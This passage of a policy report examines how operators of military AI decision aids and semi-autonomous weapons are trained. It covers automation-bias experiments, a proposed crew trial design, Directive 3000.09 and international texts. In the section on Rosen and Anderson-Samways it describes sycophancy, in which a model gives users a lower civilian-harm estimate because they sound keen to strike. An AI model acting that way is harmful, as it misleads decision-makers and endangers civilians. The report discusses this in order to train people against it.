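Neither trial included untrained doctors, so together they cannot show whether 20 hours of teaching or a better display does more good.

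### Students, civilians and short delays

None of these experiments assigned different training to people who operate weapons. Some tested pilots or doctors, who are at least professionals doing familiar work. The others tested school pupils, university students or members of the public, most of whom were learning a task they would never do again.

| What the researchers changed | People tested | Delay before the test | Did they measure rejection of good advice? |
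| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An early wrong diagnosis | 88 engineering students | Up to two hours | No |
| Missed alarms in training | 23 engineering students | Less than two hours | No |
| Lesson on automation bias | 144 students | Minutes | No |
| Text about ChatGPT | 36 school students | Minutes | Yes, and it rose |
| AI workshop | 116 school pupils | Two days | Yes, with little change |
| Ratings beside AI advice | 72 doctors | None | Only as part of an overall score |

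The longest delay between training and testing in the table is two days. Operators may first meet a serious failure months after training, and these experiments provide no evidence that its effects would last that long. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly over the next hour or so. The extra checking did not fade in that time, but the recovery of trust is a reason to expect that the checking would eventually fade too.

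The gap in the last column matters because the simulator experiments, which are the best evidence that failures in training improve checking, did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Puppart and Aru found their main effect on that measure. Until someone measures both, we can't rule out that practice with failures makes students reject more correct diagnoses, as a warning can. This seems less likely, though, because the spacecraft students responded by looking at more evidence without taking longer.

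Error rates also vary greatly between similar experiments. In two experiments that used versions of the same simulator, about 74% of Bahner and colleagues' students followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of Reichenbach and colleagues' students who had not seen a failure. An army therefore cannot assume that its own operators will err as often as the students in any one of these studies.

### A trial with air-defence crews

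A military trial could settle much of this with existing simulators. It would need to compare training with a display change, measure both over-reliance and aversion, and test people again months later. One workable design has four groups:

| | Ordinary display | Display with evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice with a faultless aid | 160 operators | 160 operators |
| Practice with failures | 160 operators | 160 operators |

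All four groups would get the same hours of practice and the same spoken warning that the aid can be wrong. In the lower two groups, the aid would fail in about one case in five, sometimes by labelling a friendly aircraft hostile and sometimes by missing a threat, and the instructor would explain each failure afterwards. The "display with evidence" would show the basis for each label, such as whether IFF is working and how long the aircraft has been descending. The failures should vary from one session to the next, since Hawley warned that crews come to treat a familiar anomaly as another drill.

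In the test, each crew would handle 80 contacts. The aid would classify 72 correctly, call four friendly aircraft hostile and fail to flag four real threats. This 10% error rate is probably higher than the aid's would be in service, but a much lower one would require very long sessions. A single missed alarm was enough to change how the students in Bahner and colleagues' study behaved, so the first error should come after at least half an hour of correct advice, and crews should get no feedback until the trial is over.

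The main outcome would be whether an operator accepts the first false "hostile" label. The researchers would also count how many of the 72 correct recommendations each operator accepted in time, and how many unflagged threats each one found. They should set the standard for success in advance. For example, they could count training as successful only if it halved acceptance of the false label and reduced acceptance of correct recommendations by no more than three percentage points, or about two contacts per session. The simulator should record which readings operators opened, and the researchers should ask them in a short interview what they concluded from those readings.

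For the sample size, suppose that 20% of operators with ordinary practice accept the false label, as in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, and that the training is worth having if it cuts this to 10%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, gives the number needed on each side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196.

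Two adjustments raise that number. Crew members influence one another, so the researchers should assign whole crews to a group, and four people in one crew provide less information than four strangers. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between crewmates, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, to 255 people on each side, or 510 in total. If a fifth of the operators leave before the last test, the trial must start with 510 ÷ 0.8, or about 640 people, in 160 crews of four. The trial compares the two groups that had failure practice with the two that did not, and the same 640 people can be used to compare the displays.

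This is a large but realistic trial, since the Israeli targeting experiments that Schneier on Security described had 2,015 participants. The number of participants needed depends heavily on the starting error rate. If operators accepted only 8% of false labels, roughly the rate at which the cadets accepted wrong advice, detecting a drop to 4% would take nearly 1,800 people.

The crews would take the test one week after training and again after six months, with new contacts each time. The second test should include a failure that nobody practised, such as the software merging two aircraft into one track. If the trained crews did better only on familiar failures, the army would have to keep adding new failures to the course. If their advantage had disappeared after six months, the army would need to run refresher sessions, and a further trial could compare different intervals between them.

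Testing whether training and the new display reinforce each other would require a larger trial. Detecting an interaction as large as the effect of training takes about four times as many people as detecting the training effect, or roughly 2,600. Several allied forces with the same equipment could share a trial of that size.

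## What rules and proposals require of operator training

Armed forces have had to write their training rules without results from any such trial. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on weapons that can act by themselves, and it binds the whole department. The international texts on military AI are not binding, and research institutes can only make recommendations.

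### Directive 3000.09

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. That phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

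Several offices share responsibility for training:

| Who | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Sets policy for training individuals, units and staffs |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develops training for operations that combine the services |
| Each service, and Special Operations Command | Trains operators, certifies that it has done so, and periodically reviews the training |
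| Combatant commanders | Use each weapon in a way that is consistent with its operators' training |
| Three senior officials | Verify the training for certain weapons before units receive them |

Operators and commanders must understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. Operators also learn the relevant doctrine and tactics so that they can use the weapon with appropriate care under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The service then certifies that they "have been trained", which is weaker than certifying that they can do the job. In the *Gettysburg* group, the Navy found that people certified in forceful backup failed to use it.

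The service that gives the training also issues the certificate. The review by the three senior officials is the main outside check, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Aegis and Patriot seem to fit the second exemption in their usual defensive roles, so training for the systems with the best-documented accidents would probably not be reviewed this way. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

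The directive is more precise about software updates: testers must look for any new "operating state" that an update creates, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order further tests of each one. If the update changes the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between states, the whole weapon may need testing again. A system with six states has up to 6 × 5 = 30 such moves, and a seventh state adds up to 12 more. The order to bring Patriot launchers to ready was dangerous because of a move between states.

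But the directive does not require services to retrain operators when testers find a new state. A service has to review its training only "periodically", and updates may soon arrive much more often than those reviews. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. A modest amendment would fix the problem by requiring testers to report each new state to the instructors, and crews to practise with it before the update reaches their consoles.

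The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum is meant to expand training while revoking guardrails from the Biden administration. The provisions described here are from the 2023 version. Michael Horowitz, whose experiments with Kahn tested automation bias, was the Pentagon official in charge of that version. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

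Public descriptions of Directive 3000.09 are not always accurate. The 2023 text allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, but a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive also requires tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it, although NOTUS writes that it lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

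### The analyst whom the directive leaves out

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that the directive's biggest omission is decision-support systems. They think officials have paid these systems little attention on the mistaken assumption that software that only advises leaves human judgement intact.

The directive's text mostly supports them. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and it defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The boundary is odd because a semi-autonomous weapon may itself identify targets, rank them and point them out to the operator. The directive therefore covers software that ranks threats inside Aegis, but probably not similar software in a headquarters. It requires a certificate for a sailor at an Aegis console but not for an analyst who passes a Maven target to a commander,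 although other Pentagon rules may require that analyst to have some training.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive. Each engagement that relied on AI to find or recommend a target would have one named person in the chain of command accountable for it. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process, and the system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. Operators, commanders and technical staff would learn how these systems fail, but the memo does not specify who would test them.

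Some of the failures on their list would be new to most military instructors. One is sycophancy, in which a model gives users the answers they want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when a higher one would hinder the mission. Instructors could demonstrate this by having two groups of trainees ask about the same strike, one sounding keen to go ahead and the other doubtful, and then comparing the estimates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that people who keep deferring to AI will lose the ability to assess a target themselves. To prevent that, analysts would need regular practice at building a case for a target without the software, since a lecture on failure modes would not be enough.

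Like the checking of Maven's targets, the review requirement depends on staffing. A headquarters that adopted the rule without adding people would either strike far fewer targets or turn the reviews into a formality.

Congress may close part of the gap. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to NOTUS, it would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, which would extend the rules beyond weapons to planning software. The Arms Control Association reports that systems would have to give their human controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

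The published reviews of Patriot did not include near misses. The bill deals more with equipment than with operators, though, and it relies on the Pentagon's operational testers, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers more people. More than 50 governments have endorsed it. Under its training clause, states should train everyone who uses a military AI system or approves its use, including both analysts and commanders, to understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to use it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons.

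The declaration is not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance. It mentions automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. A government could satisfy the clause with a course that taught officers to distrust every recommendation, and some of the short lessons in the experiments led people to reject good advice more often.

Negotiators in Geneva have concentrated on weapons. The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2023 report, which members adopted by consensus, lists "appropriate training and instructions for human operators" among the measures that states should take when necessary. The report leaves each state to decide what training is "appropriate", which is what an inspector would most need to know. The group then worked on a draft text for a possible agreement, and negotiations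 continued in 2026. The May 2025 draft centres on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It covers weapons that engage targets without a human user's intervention, so it would exclude a system like Maven, whose targets a person approves.

### Qualifications that survive an update

CSET makes five proposals for decision-support systems. They are more practical than the official texts because they assign work to particular people in a unit. Commanders would decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system. Operators in lethal operations would have to pass examinations suited to their roles, and units would need repeated certification. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, a role modelled on existing safety programmes, to spread knowledge of AI and report mishaps to a higher authority. That officer would also record system flaws and user mistakes.

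All five would be fairly easy to run in a unit with stable software and stable staff. Few units have either, so each proposal needs some additions:

| Proposal | When the software changes | When people leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria for deployment | Approve a particular version, and decide again for a new model | Go through the criteria at every handover |
| Operator examinations | Give a short test on what has changed | Test newcomers on this unit's version, even if they qualified elsewhere |
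| Unit certification | Repeat it if modes or error rates change | Repeat it after a set number of departures |
| Responsible AI officer | Brief every watch on the update | Overlap with the next officer |
| Incident records | Note the version and settings in use | Keep the records with the unit and teach from them |

A commander might approve a detector for finding trucks in a desert in clear weather. An update could then improve its average accuracy but make it worse at recognising trucks under camouflage nets. The old approval would still look valid, and experienced operators would be more at risk than newcomers because they had learned to trust the earlier version on those targets. They would need a short list of what had got worse, followed by practice on examples, more than another general course.

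Team certificates quickly go out of date as staff leave. Suppose each member of a four-person crew has a 5% chance of leaving in any month. The chance that all four are still there after six months is 0.95^24, or about 29%, and after a year it is about 9%. An annual certificate would usually describe a crew that no longer existed. The Army's habit of rotating people out of Patriot crews caused a similar loss of experience. A certificate that lapsed after, say, the second departure would better reflect the crew's condition, though commanders would dislike losing a certified crew in the middle of a deployment. They could limit the disruption by having newcomers rehearse with the crew before anyone left.

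The responsible AI officer may have the hardest job, because if the unit's errors come from a commander who wants more targets per hour, the officer has to report a superior. CSET's proposed line to a higher authority helps only if that authority is required to respond. The commands that received reports of faults in Patriot training had no such requirement.

CSET also suggests that units share performance figures with data scientists and testers. These figures can reveal over-reliance only if the records include recommendations that operators rejected and what later turned out to be true. Accident records alone would show how often operators wrongly trusted the system, but not how often they wrongly doubted it.

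### Who gets the blame

Training rules can shift blame for design or policy faults onto operators. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. Excluding the software is hard to dispute, since it cannot be held to account in court, but the statement also leaves out the people who designed the tool, bought it and decided that it was ready. Once a service has certified an operator as trained, an investigator can more easily treat the operator's next error as a personal failure.

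The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in April 2026 that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". Much of what determines whether people can oversee a system is fixed before a unit receives it, as Ding found with decisions in the concept stage. ARI would therefore require developers to prove a system's robustness and explainability before they win a contract, and to publish its known failures and suitable uses on a standard card.

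Directive 3000.09 gives this objection some support. It requires displays to be readily understandable "to trained operators", so a contractor could defend a confusing console by saying that the operators needed more training. But the directive also counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as system failures, and requires designers to minimise them. An investigator who applied that definition would have to ask why the design made the error likely.

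The usual reply is that people need training however good the design is. CSET points out that some uncertainty, such as what an enemy will do next, cannot be eliminated, so users will always need judgement. Even an excellent tool should stay switched off in some conditions, and someone has to recognise them.

This reply is right, but it does not address the complaint about blame, because an operator can need training and still be the wrong person to punish. Training operators does not fix policy either. Israeli analysts who knew Lavender's reported error rate were still working to a standard of evidence that their commanders had lowered. In practice, the two sides want compatible things, since an instructor would also need ARI's card of known failures to plan a course. Examination results could also help settle particular disputes. If most of a well-taught class makes the same mistake at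 the same screen, the service should change the screen. If it teaches a workaround instead, it should keep the fault on the developer's list with a date for fixing it, so that the workaround does not become permanent.

### No pass mark

None of the official texts specifies a measurable standard of competence. Directive 3000.09 calls for "adequate" training, the declaration for sufficient understanding, and the UN group's report for "appropriate" training. The directive also calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the machine's autonomy and a certification process for the people who test it, but sets no equivalent threshold for operators. CSET's examinations would need a pass mark, which each service would presumably choose.

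ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. This minimum doesn't address the person's ability to decide well, and it would have made little difference in the best-documented accidents. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute by the British estimate, and the captain of *Vincennes* had more than three minutes.

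Individual services set measurable standards for particular consoles, but these can measure the wrong thing. For example, Patriot trainees could meet the standard for every separate task without understanding the battle. A better examination would count the system's wrong recommendations that an operator accepts and the right ones they reject.

Such an examination would have to be long. Suppose a service wants to fail operators who accept one false "hostile" label in ten. Such an operator has a 0.9^n chance of rejecting n false labels in a row, which drops below 5% only when n reaches 29. If the simulated aid mislabels one contact in 20, the operator has to work through 580 contacts. Raising the share of false labels would shorten the test, but operators would soon notice and become unusually suspicious.

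A service could instead pool results across a unit. If ten operators each face three false labels, the 30 results are enough for a rough estimate of the unit's error rate, though the average could mask one poor operator. The service would also have to decide how long a pass remained valid. The experiments offer little help with that because they tested people soon after training.
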